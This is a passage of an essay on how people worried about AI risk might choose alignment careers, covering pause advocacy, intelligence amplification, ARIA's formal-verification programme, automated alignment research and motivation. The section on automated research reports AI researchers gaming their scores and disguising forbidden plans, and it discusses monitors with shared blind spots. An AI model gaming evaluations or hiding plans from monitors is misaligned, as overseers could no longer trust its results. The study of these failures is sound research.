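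The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August there were 1,324, and Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement noticeably increased his hope of survival, partly because he took so much support as a good sign in itself.

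This request is close to MIRI's off-switch, but people can support it without sharing MIRI's pessimism. Its text begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though this is not guaranteed. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% may want a working way to halt AI development as much as someone at 60%. Unlike the request, MIRI's position is that governments should halt it now.

Signing is also a much smaller commitment than changing careers. The signatures are good evidence that concern is common inside the companies, but they don't show what the signatories will do when a slowdown threatens their own projects. The tools the signatories asked for would probably include ways to verify how large groups of AI chips are being used, which MIRI's governance team already studies. The statement will have helped if governments build such tools and companies accept limits that cost them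 money, but the signatories' hopes will have been misplaced if the companies praise the idea of pacing and fight every specific limit.

### Making people more intelligent

Benson-Tilsen considers work towards a pause a top priority, but he thinks people would waste a pause if nobody was working on a lasting solution. He proposes human intelligence amplification, which he thinks could also help people keep a ban in force. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability and should leave the problem to enhanced humans.

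Benson-Tilsen is very pessimistic about alignment. In his *FAQ*, he compares solving it within 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in that time. He is less sure than many of his colleagues that AGI is near, because he thinks current systems mostly copy skills from human data and still learn much less efficiently than people. The timing matters because his preferred method, reprogenetics, would let parents choose genes for their future children, who would then need about 20 years to grow up.

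He gives a calculation to show that such slow work can still be valuable. Suppose there is a constant chance h that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − h)^n. If enhanced humans would save the world in year 50, and extra effort now would let them do it in year 40, the effort prevents a catastrophe whenever AGI would have arrived between those dates. The chance of that is

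(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds a lower and a higher figure.

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI more likely than not by | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Reduction in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | year 35 | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | year 14 | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | year 7 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
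| 20% | year 4 | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Even someone who expects AGI within seven years can think this work might lower the risk by a percentage point. But the benefit almost disappears at a yearly chance of 20%.

Assuming that the yearly chance stays constant matters a lot. At 10% a year, AGI has a 79% chance of arriving within 15 years. Another person might also give it about 80%, but think that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, researchers must be missing something important and the yearly chance will fall to 2%. On her estimates, saving the world ten years earlier would reduce the risk by 2.2 points, more than twice as much as with a constant 10%. Two people with nearly the same timelines for the next 15 years can therefore disagree about this work because of what they expect after that.

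The calculation also assumes that AGI always leads to doom, that nothing else saves the world first, that the method works, that the people it produces save the world, and that extra effort can gain ten years. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, and enhanced humans have a 20% chance of preventing it. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, the benefit falls from 5.2 percentage points to about 0.6. If it is 10%, the benefit falls from 1.0 to about 0.1.

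One person alone is also unlikely to gain ten years. Under the same assumptions and a yearly chance of 5%, moving the date from year 50 to year 49 would lower the risk by about one in 2,000, and gaining a single week would lower it by roughly one in 100,000. That could still be worth a career if the assumptions are even roughly right, but nobody has good evidence for the 20%.

Some people who like the goal would rather enhance adults, because that wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such a project if it were as large as the Manhattan Project. He doubts that adult methods would be faster without one. Researchers can already learn which genes affect intelligence by studying living people, whereas each attempt to improve an adult brain might take months or years and yield one result.

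Other objections concern harm. Benson-Tilsen made his case to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, in the essay *New cause area*. He said there that he was still unsure whether more intelligent people would lower the risk from AI. One reader feared that such people might be as dangerous as misaligned AI if they lacked compassion. Some of them might also join AI companies and help build AGI sooner.

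Another reader argued that even if the inventors opposed racism and coercion, they wouldn't control how governments used the technology. People who saw others as genetically inferior have repeatedly committed atrocities. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenic policies, that the technology should be cheap and open to everyone, and that nobody should use its benefits to humanity as a reason to pressure parents. These conditions are sensible, but enforcing them would take laws and public support. By his rough estimate, only 30% of the public approve of using such methods to raise intelligence.

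The field has produced useful genetic data and some of the necessary biology, but it has not yet greatly increased anyone's intelligence. The bet will fail if AGI arrives before any enhanced children have grown up. Even if AGI takes much longer, the bet could still fail, for example if the genes that now predict intelligence turn out to have little effect when parents select them.

### Safeguarded AI and mathematical guarantees

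Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a mathematical approach to AI safety through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began under David Dalrymple, an engineer known as davidad. He hoped to show that AI systems could do useful work in areas such as energy grids, with safety guarantees that people could check. People with different p(doom)s could support this work if they doubt that testing alone can show a powerful system is safe.

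Tests show how a program behaves in the cases someone has tried. With formal verification, an engineer states exactly what the program must do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program does this in every case. A small, trusted program then checks each step. Finding the proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is mechanical, so people can rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

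The original plan included £18 million for a non-profit that would build AI systems specialised in this work. ARIA ended the selection process in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected general models to soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

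ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. The plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, which the agency says rapid progress has ruled out. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains as an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 focuses on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software, and on using those tools for cybersecurity.

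The programme and its early projects are still running. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme has not yet produced its main results, so it is too early to say whether it has succeeded.

Progress in AI overtook part of the plan before anyone could find out whether it would have worked. Ambitious projects that take years often face this risk, and ARIA handled it well by stopping early. Dalrymple also said that shorter timelines made it important to have an effect sooner, and that software gives quicker feedback than physical systems. Believing that AGI may be near can lead some researchers to take a long shot and others to choose work they can finish.

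The new goal is also further from alignment. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from internet attacks. A proof could show that the firewall blocks everything its designers specified, but not that they specified the right things or that an AI system on the other side has good intentions. Verified software might limit the damage from a misaligned system, but it wouldn't make the system aligned.

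ARIA's latest funding call includes a direct test of proof-based guarantees. Some teams will build and verify critical components, and others will try to break them. If attackers keep getting in through details the proofs left out, or if AI agents can verify only toy examples, the guarantees are less useful than ARIA hopes.

### Letting AI systems do the research

Another way to respond to fast AI progress is to use it for alignment research. This appeals to people who think known kinds of research can succeed but humans will be too slow at doing it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests of this idea so far. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

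They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small model. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again. The copies could read each other's results, but they weren't allowed to train the small model on answers from a stronger one.

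The score combined three to five public tests of the same failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. The AI researchers therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on some tests and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

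For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from training against only one test did not carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven failures that these ideas covered, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unequal because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. The experiment still shows that AI researchers can try far more methods than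 people can, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 an hour that the humans received.

In a smaller experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the hope that each model can help align the next, but the two models were close in ability, and Chen and colleagues judged the result by the same kind of score that Sonnet 5 had been working to improve.

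Chen and colleagues found their AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI researcher resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. The main detector was another copy of Opus 4.8, which may share the blind spots of the copies it was checking. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

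A pessimist's main objection is that all ten failures were already easy to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Irving, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and three co-authors argue that automated research could fail even if the AI systems doing it are honest. Much of alignment involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so the research might look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system while believing they had aligned it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check.

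The experiment is also little reassurance to someone who thinks the field is pursuing the wrong ideas. The AI researchers usually settled on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues required more novel proposals, the winning method did much better in audits of power-seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. Automation might therefore complete a sound research programme much faster, but it could also produce thousands of variations on an approach that cannot work.

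A fairer test for the pessimists would use problems whose answers the experimenters know but the AI researchers and their human supervisors don't. For example, the experimenters could give a model a flaw that no existing test detects, ask the AI researchers whether the model is safe, and see whether the supervisors accept a wrong answer. If AI researchers found such flaws reliably, even in models more capable than themselves, the case for relying on them would be much stronger. If they often declared a flawed model safe and convinced their supervisors, faster research would mainly give people false confidence sooner.

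## One person's choice: ability, feedback and motivation

Even if a field needs more people on a bold project, it may not need any particular person on it. Someone choosing a career also has to ask how well she would do the work, and whether she could keep at it for years without much sign of success. So two people who agree about the odds and about what the field neglects can still have good reasons to choose differently.

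### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Career advisers use "personal fit" to mean how well someone would do a job compared with the other people who might do it. Fit matters most in work where results differ greatly from person to person, as they often do in theoretical research.

Suppose Maya and Tom both give humanity a 10% chance of survival (a p(doom) of 90%). They are considering the same theoretical project, which would raise that chance to 50% if it succeeded. Maya has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it succeed, and Tom has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Either could instead raise the chance of survival from 10% to 10.01% by joining a team that finds and fixes faults in current models.

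On average, Maya would add 0.04 percentage points by working on the theory, four times what she would add on the team. Tom would add 0.004 points by working on it, less than half of what he would add on the team. So Maya should choose the bold project and Tom the incremental work, even though they are equally pessimistic. The two options are equally good for someone with a 1 in 4,000 chance of making the theory succeed.

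Changing their p(doom) makes less difference than one might expect. The table shows how much each of them would add to the chance of survival, on average, if success and team work always multiplied the odds by the same amounts as in the example. The figures are in thousandths of a percentage point.

| Chance of survival before | Maya works on the theory | Tom works on the theory | Either joins the team |
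|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 0.9 | 10 |

In every row, Tom should join the team, but Maya should work on the theory unless survival is already very likely. A newcomer with these options would therefore learn more from finding out whether she is more like Tom or Maya than whether humanity's chance of survival is 1% or 50%.

Nobody can know their chance of success this precisely, but she can look for evidence. Having already solved research problems that nobody set for her is strong evidence, and so is an offer to collaborate from someone who knows the subject well and has no reason to flatter her. Interest in the subject is weaker evidence of talent, though it may help her persist, and her pessimism about alignment isn't evidence either way.

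Comparative advantage is a slightly different idea about how people should divide work between them, and it can lead someone to take a job that isn't her best. Suppose a small group needs one theorist and one engineer. In the units of the table, Maya would add 40 as the theorist or 30 as the engineer, while her colleague Ines would add 25 as the theorist but only 5 as the engineer. If Maya is the theorist and Ines the engineer, they add 45 in total. If they swap jobs, they add 55. Maya is better than Ines at both jobs, but she should do the engineering because Ines would add so little as the engineer.

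This matters mainly when a group can't easily hire someone else. In a large field, the group may find another engineer, which would let Maya return to theory. She still has to consider who else is doing the work, because returns diminish as more people do it, but she doesn't have to take every job her colleagues do badly.

People who have just become pessimistic may skip these questions. In April 2022, after Yudkowsky's essay alarmed many readers, Ruby Bloom, who has helped run the online forum LessWrong, published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. One reader replied that most people on the forum seemed to recommend quitting one's job and borrowing money for an advanced degree in machine learning, and that a layperson couldn't tell whether they were right.

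Others answered that nobody should need a loan, because funders would pay for retraining or a trial period, and that an advanced degree might not be the best way to learn. One suggested starting with comparative advantage, and another listed jobs in software engineering, operations and governance. Bloom advised patience, because people may not yet be in a position to contribute and can use the time to get into one.

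### What bold work costs the person who does it

Someone who fixes faults in current models may learn within a week whether a change worked, while a theorist working on systems that don't exist yet may wait years. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) names two scientists who had long waits like this, Andrew Wiles while proving Fermat's Last Theorem and Frederick Sanger while developing a method for reading DNA. The cell biologist James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, recalled five years of failure before the first sign that his work was succeeding.

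Stories like these can keep a researcher going, but she hears them only about people who succeeded. Someone whose idea will never work may also fail for five years, so the researcher can't tell from her own failures whether her idea will eventually work.

Slow feedback also makes self-deception easier. A theorist can produce new definitions, small theorems and well-received essays, which all feel like progress, without getting any closer to a usable method. Suppose she reviews her project every six months for five years. If the project is hopeless but has a 20% chance of producing something encouraging before each review, there is an 89% chance that at least one review will go well, so she will probably find a reason to continue if she counts any good news as one.

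Funding is uncertain as well. In the magazine Nautilus, Jon Lorsch, director of one of the US National Institutes of Health, says he thinks that most scientists don't want to be conservative, but that tight budgets and the constant worry about losing a grant discourage them from starting risky research. An independent alignment researcher on a one-year grant has the same worry, and may have no university post to fall back on.

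If the project fails, she may be left with few publications, and with skills that other employers don't want. Even success might not establish her as an ordinary success would. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) argues that scientists with conservative projects can train students to continue them, while a risky success is often hard to repeat. The conservative scientists then have more successors, and their approach spreads even if nobody decides it is better.

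The same paper describes an earlier argument that risky science has a free-rider problem. Every scientist benefits when somebody tries a risky idea, but each would rather somebody else tried it. In alignment, a success might benefit everyone alive, but a researcher whose attempt fails loses years of her own work. She may reasonably accept that risk, but people who want bold attempts in the field shouldn't rely on researchers ignoring it.

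### Trials, stopping rules and critics

A trial can help someone who doesn't know whether she is more like Maya or Tom. Suppose Lena gives herself a 20% chance of being like Maya and an 80% chance of being like Tom, and puts the chance of survival at 10%. In the table's units, she would add an average of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 by working on the theory, slightly more than the 10 she would add on the team. So if she had to decide today, she should choose the theory.

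But Lena could first spend six months on a test problem that 80% of people like Maya would solve and 20% of people like Tom would. She has a 32% chance of solving it. If she does, the chance that she is like Maya rises to 50%, and the theory is worth 22. If she doesn't, the chance falls to about 6%, the theory is worth about 6, and she should join the team. With the trial, the average value of her career rises to 13.8, nearly a quarter more than if she had committed at once. Six months is only 2.5% of a twenty-year career, so the trial is well worth the time.

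The calculation assumes that Lena will leave if she fails. After six months, she will have colleagues, a half-finished paper and excuses for her lack of progress, which will make it harder to leave. She should write down beforehand what result would end the project. If she hopes to prove that a training method can't give a system hidden goals, she might promise to stop unless she can prove it within nine months for a toy system with three possible goals. A vague rule like "stop if it isn't going well" wouldn't help, because she could always decide that it was going well enough.

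A strict rule can also end a good project. Stopping Rothman after two years without a success would have ended research that later won a Nobel Prize. The solution is to test for something that should happen early if the idea is sound, even when the final result is far away. Some projects have no such test, but the researcher can at least decide how many years and how much money she is prepared to lose. That limits the damage but doesn't help her judge whether the idea is good.

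Outside critics help most if they see the rule before the work starts. A critic who expects the project to fail can say if the test is too easy and judge the result when the time is up. Lena shouldn't ask only friends who share her p(doom), since they may be as desperate for good news as she is.

She can also protect the rest of her career. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the three who wrote about Wiles and Sanger, recommends funding scientists independently of particular projects, so that they can spread risk across everything they are working on. He also recommends rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did. A researcher with such a grant could spend most of her time on a bold theory and the rest on work that will almost certainly produce a paper. But some theoretical problems need a person's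 full attention, and working on them half the time may achieve much less than half as much.

### Evidence on risky research

The best-known evidence that funding affects how bold research is comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables agreed in advance and little tolerance for failure.

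HHMI chooses outstanding people, so a simple comparison with NIH scientists would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records made them plausible HHMI choices, then compared how the two groups' output changed after the HHMI appointments. They estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and their papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into new topics and had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work.

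The rise in flops is good evidence that these scientists were taking more risks, not just getting more attention. Prestige still explains part of their success. In another study, Azoulay and different colleagues looked at more than 3,600 papers that 424 HHMI investigators had published just before their appointments. According to The Scientist, the papers received 12% more citations than expected, though the appointments couldn't have improved work already in print. If the number of papers above a citation threshold falls with the square of the threshold, a 12% boost would add about 25% to the number in the top group, which is substantial but well short of 96%.

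The comparison also can't show which feature of the HHMI appointments mattered, because the scientists got more freedom, more time and more tolerance for failure all at once. And HHMI chose scientists who had already done excellent work. A new alignment researcher with no track record might make much worse use of five unsupervised years, which is another reason to begin with a short trial and lengthen the grant if it goes well.

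In a 2015 journal article, Foster and colleagues studied what happens to scientists who take such risks without special funding. They used the abstracts of about 6.5 million biomedical papers to build a network that linked two chemicals if they had appeared in the same paper. They could then see whether a later paper repeated a known link, connected two known chemicals for the first time or introduced a new chemical.

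Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though there were 22 times as many unexplored links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many by 2008. Many of the unexplored links must have been worthless, but it is hard to believe that so few had become worth trying.

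Among published papers, unusual ones received more citations on average. The table shows the average number of citations for papers from 1983 to 2002. The last column shows the chance of publication a riskier project would need to match the expected citations of a conservative project with a 90% chance.

| Type of paper | Average citations | Chance of publication needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 90% |
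| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 69% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues thought risky projects probably failed more often than this, so a scientist who wanted only citations should avoid them. They couldn't check, because a project that fails completely leaves no paper to count. The riskier papers also varied more in how much attention they attracted, from very little to a great deal.

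Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists occasionally take risks in the hope of extraordinary recognition. They found that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than typical scientists. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that a typical scientist who takes such risks has a good chance of winning a prize.

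For someone worried about AI, these findings measure the wrong reward. Citations can help her earn a living, but a project that makes human survival slightly more likely could be worth doing even if it ruins her career. The findings are more useful for estimating the personal sacrifice, which a funder could reduce. They also give her a reason to be careful with advice, since a supervisor who tells her to choose the safer project may be right about her career without having any view on humanity's chances.

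### Mood and the odds

Someone may have chosen suitable work and still be too miserable to do it. The "grimometer" that Ladish detached comes from an essay by Soares of MIRI, who thinks many people have an internal gauge of how grim the world is and feel obliged to match their mood to it.

Soares compares people who grow grimmer with each piece of bad news to a film detective who clenches his jaw a little more at each setback in his search for a kidnapped child. He says the gauge of grimness has perhaps a dozen settings, while the world has billions of people and millions of deaths from disease every year, so anyone who set the gauge by the state of the world would have to leave it at maximum for life. He recommends being grim when the work in front of you is hard and relaxing when you have the chance to rest. In his view, you can take in terrible news, resolve to do something about it, and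 then enjoy an afternoon at a picnic.

This advice is compatible with any p(doom). *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* gives a related reason for the advice, that gloomy feelings are useful only when they concern something a person can affect. A researcher who worries about a mistake in her own experiment may find it, but worrying about the part of the risk she can't change only makes her tired.

Yudkowsky proposed that people work for "dignity", measured by how much they improve the log odds of survival, as a way to stay motivated. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes his reasoning that people may lose the will to continue if humanity's chances are so poor that doubling them takes them "from 0% to 0%", whereas earning a little more dignity is a goal they can reach.

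*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes two alternatives to changing the goal. People could change their psychology so that hopeless work no longer discourages them, but few manage it. They could also persuade themselves that some plan is likely to work, but one false belief tends to lead to others, and they would soon make poor predictions about AI. Changing the goal seems safer, though someone who treats collecting bits as an end in itself can still choose the wrong project, as the example of Projects A and B showed.

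Yudkowsky's stated reason depends on the odds being terrible, since nobody would treat doubling a 10% chance of survival as no gain. But even at 10%, hardly anyone will double the odds alone. Tom's work on the team adds a hundredth of a percentage point, which he may find just as discouraging when humanity has an even chance as when it has almost none. A goal he can reach by his own efforts might help him at any p(doom).

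Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that looking for a dignified plan is different from looking for one that works. In a passage Bloom quotes in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Turner imagines that his mother is trapped in a vault. He would want a plan that gets her out, not a dignified attempt that leaves her inside. Bloom answers that the two searches differ only if you are bad at making dignified plans.

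Bloom is right, given how Yudkowsky defines dignity. Turner's point is about what people do in practice, and he may be right about some of them. Someone who wants to have made a respectable effort could stop when her effort looks respectable. But insisting on winning could lead her to talk herself into a fantasy, which is Bloom's worry about Ladish's approach. When Bloom's wife had cancer, which she survived, he did many things because he didn't want to look back and think of something that might have helped. It is hard to say whether that was dignity or a determination to win.

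These are claims about what keeps people working, and a survey of AI researchers could not settle them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up. Another found it a relief to stop pretending that a plan would succeed. A colleague of Yudkowsky's recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works, which seems sensible because people vary so much. Someone who does this should judge each attitude by the work she finishes, because an attitude can be comforting without making her more useful.

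### Living with a high p(doom)

Bloom's longest treatment of the subject is *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, from April 2025. He compares his situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone he knows has the illness, including his infant daughter. He thinks doom is very likely, but he can't rule out a lucky escape and wonders whether to put the chance of one at 3% or 5%.

He draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy in which people learn to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. He accepts his feelings but still wants to change the situation, and he refuses to feel better by believing something more pleasant or by never thinking about the subject. In his experience, grief that he doesn't fight is more likely to recede for a while, and he can enjoy a meal or time with his child even when it doesn't.

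The guide also recommends sleep, friends, hobbies and thinking for fun, partly because people need these things to work well. Bloom adds that someone in the middle of the logistic success curve has more reason to sacrifice such pleasures than someone at the bottom, where extra effort improves the odds less. Here the odds do affect how a person should live, and the hopelessness of the situation would be a poor reason to work oneself to exhaustion.

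Bloom says feelings distort people's estimates of the odds. Low mood seems to make all of a person's predictions more negative. Certainty of doom can be tempting because it is easier to bear than not knowing, and because someone who has already given up hope is less hurt by the next piece of bad news. He is describing himself and people he knows, without measurements, but his claims are plausible enough to guard against.

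The effect could be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a woman who normally puts p(doom) at 80% moves to 95% during a bad month, although nothing has happened in AI. If she is unsure whether humanity's chance of survival is 1% or 50%, as in the earlier example, that change is enough to switch her preference from the safe Project A to the version of Project B that can backfire. She could guard against this by writing down her estimate and reasons when she is well, and by waiting until she has recovered before acting on a new estimate. Cheerful people should do the same, since a good month can also distort an estimate.

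Bloom thinks some depression is a normal response to expecting doom, but people can get stuck in it. For those who can think of nothing else, he recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They need help whether or not their p(doom) is correct.

### Whether gloomy messages lead to action

People who publicise their pessimism often hope it will move others to act. No experiment seems to have tested this for careers in alignment, but one has tested it for climate change. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a comparison group. One intervention presented the consequences of climate change in a way meant to provoke negative emotions.

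The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Vlasceanu and colleagues also gave participants a tedious computer task in which they could get real trees planted by continuing to work. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of it, and several, including the gloomy one, made them do less.

The result doesn't show that pessimism makes alignment researchers lazy. Most participants were members of the public who saw one message and then did a dull task for a few minutes. A person choosing a career may have thought about AI for years and can look for work she enjoys. Many participants would also already have heard the bad news about climate change.

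The difference between sharing and effort probably carries over to some extent, because posting a frightening forecast takes seconds and retraining takes years. An organisation that wants more researchers shouldn't judge a gloomy essay by how many people share it. It could randomly assign different messages to people who have asked about a training programme, then count how many in each group are still doing useful work two years later.

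## Whether a pessimist should work on something else

The argument for bold attempts compares them only with other work on AI risk. Someone who thinks humanity will probably fail could also leave the field and fight malaria, or spend more time with her children. Philosophers have offered two arguments that a high risk is itself a reason to leave. A simpler doubt is whether one person can affect the outcome at all.

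### Why a high risk can make the work less valuable

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that pessimism weakens the case for reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Many people think this work has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future, and they often also think the risk this century is high. Thorstad's models suggest that the second belief undermines the first.

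His simplest model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for what may follow, which adds up to v/r. The work is therefore worth

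fr × v/r = fv

If the same risk returns every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth one century. Pessimism weakens the case for working on the risk if reductions are measured in percentage points. Lowering this century's risk by one point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20%, and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%.

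The work still has value under this model, since a twentieth of a century is five years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be justified by their benefits to people alive today, but he argues that a pessimist can't assume these efforts outweigh everything else. In the model, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

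The main reply is that the risk may fall sharply once humanity has survived a dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. The table shows the value under Thorstad's model, in centuries of human life, of lowering this century's risk by one percentage point if the risk drops to 0.1% a century after that period.

| How long the danger lasts | Risk of 20% a century until then | Risk of 90% a century until then |
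|---|---|---|
| For ever | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Five centuries | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| Two centuries | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| One century | 10 | 10 |

If the danger ends with this century, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth the same to a pessimist as to an optimist. If it lasts for two centuries, someone who puts the risk at 90% per century should value that reduction much less, because she expects that even if humanity survives this century, it will perish in the next. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same daily chance all year. The first should spend a lot on protection, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should enjoy the time she has left.

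Most pessimists about alignment expect one dangerous transition, after which either misaligned systems have destroyed humanity or aligned ones can protect it from other threats. Thorstad rejects three other reasons for expecting the risk to fall: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. But he sets the argument about AI aside in a footnote as too large for the paper. One reader of Riley Harris's summary found this very unsatisfactory, since AGI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, a temporary period of high risk. Another reader thought Thorstad was right to leave the argument out, and called the idea that aligned AI will fix everything "severely unproven".

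It is uncertain whether solving alignment would end the danger. Rival states with perfectly obedient AI systems could still fight a catastrophic war, so considerable risk might remain. However, a pessimist doesn't need to be confident that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it ends after this century and a 99% chance that a 20% risk per century continues forever. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 0.15 centuries, three times the figure in the simple model, and two-thirds of that value comes from the 1% chance. In a comment on an online forum, Thorstad agreed that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis that the danger will end can restore astronomical value on many assumptions.

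### The doomed rock climber

Thorstad argues that safety work may be less valuable than people think. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that it may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. She will soon fall and break a few bones if she doesn't get it, but nobody should give it to her, because she would then climb higher before falling, and the fall may kill her.

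The argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They consider three replies, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism.

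Optimists reject the first premise, claiming that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that achieving near-perfect safety is like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, while doing damage takes no such precision. If people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect may on average match its power to harm, but a brief lapse could be enough to cause disaster.

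People who favor mitigation reject the second premise. They accept that the climber will fall, but put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they think that limiting the damage from a very powerful system would also require near-perfection, and deaths cannot be reversed.

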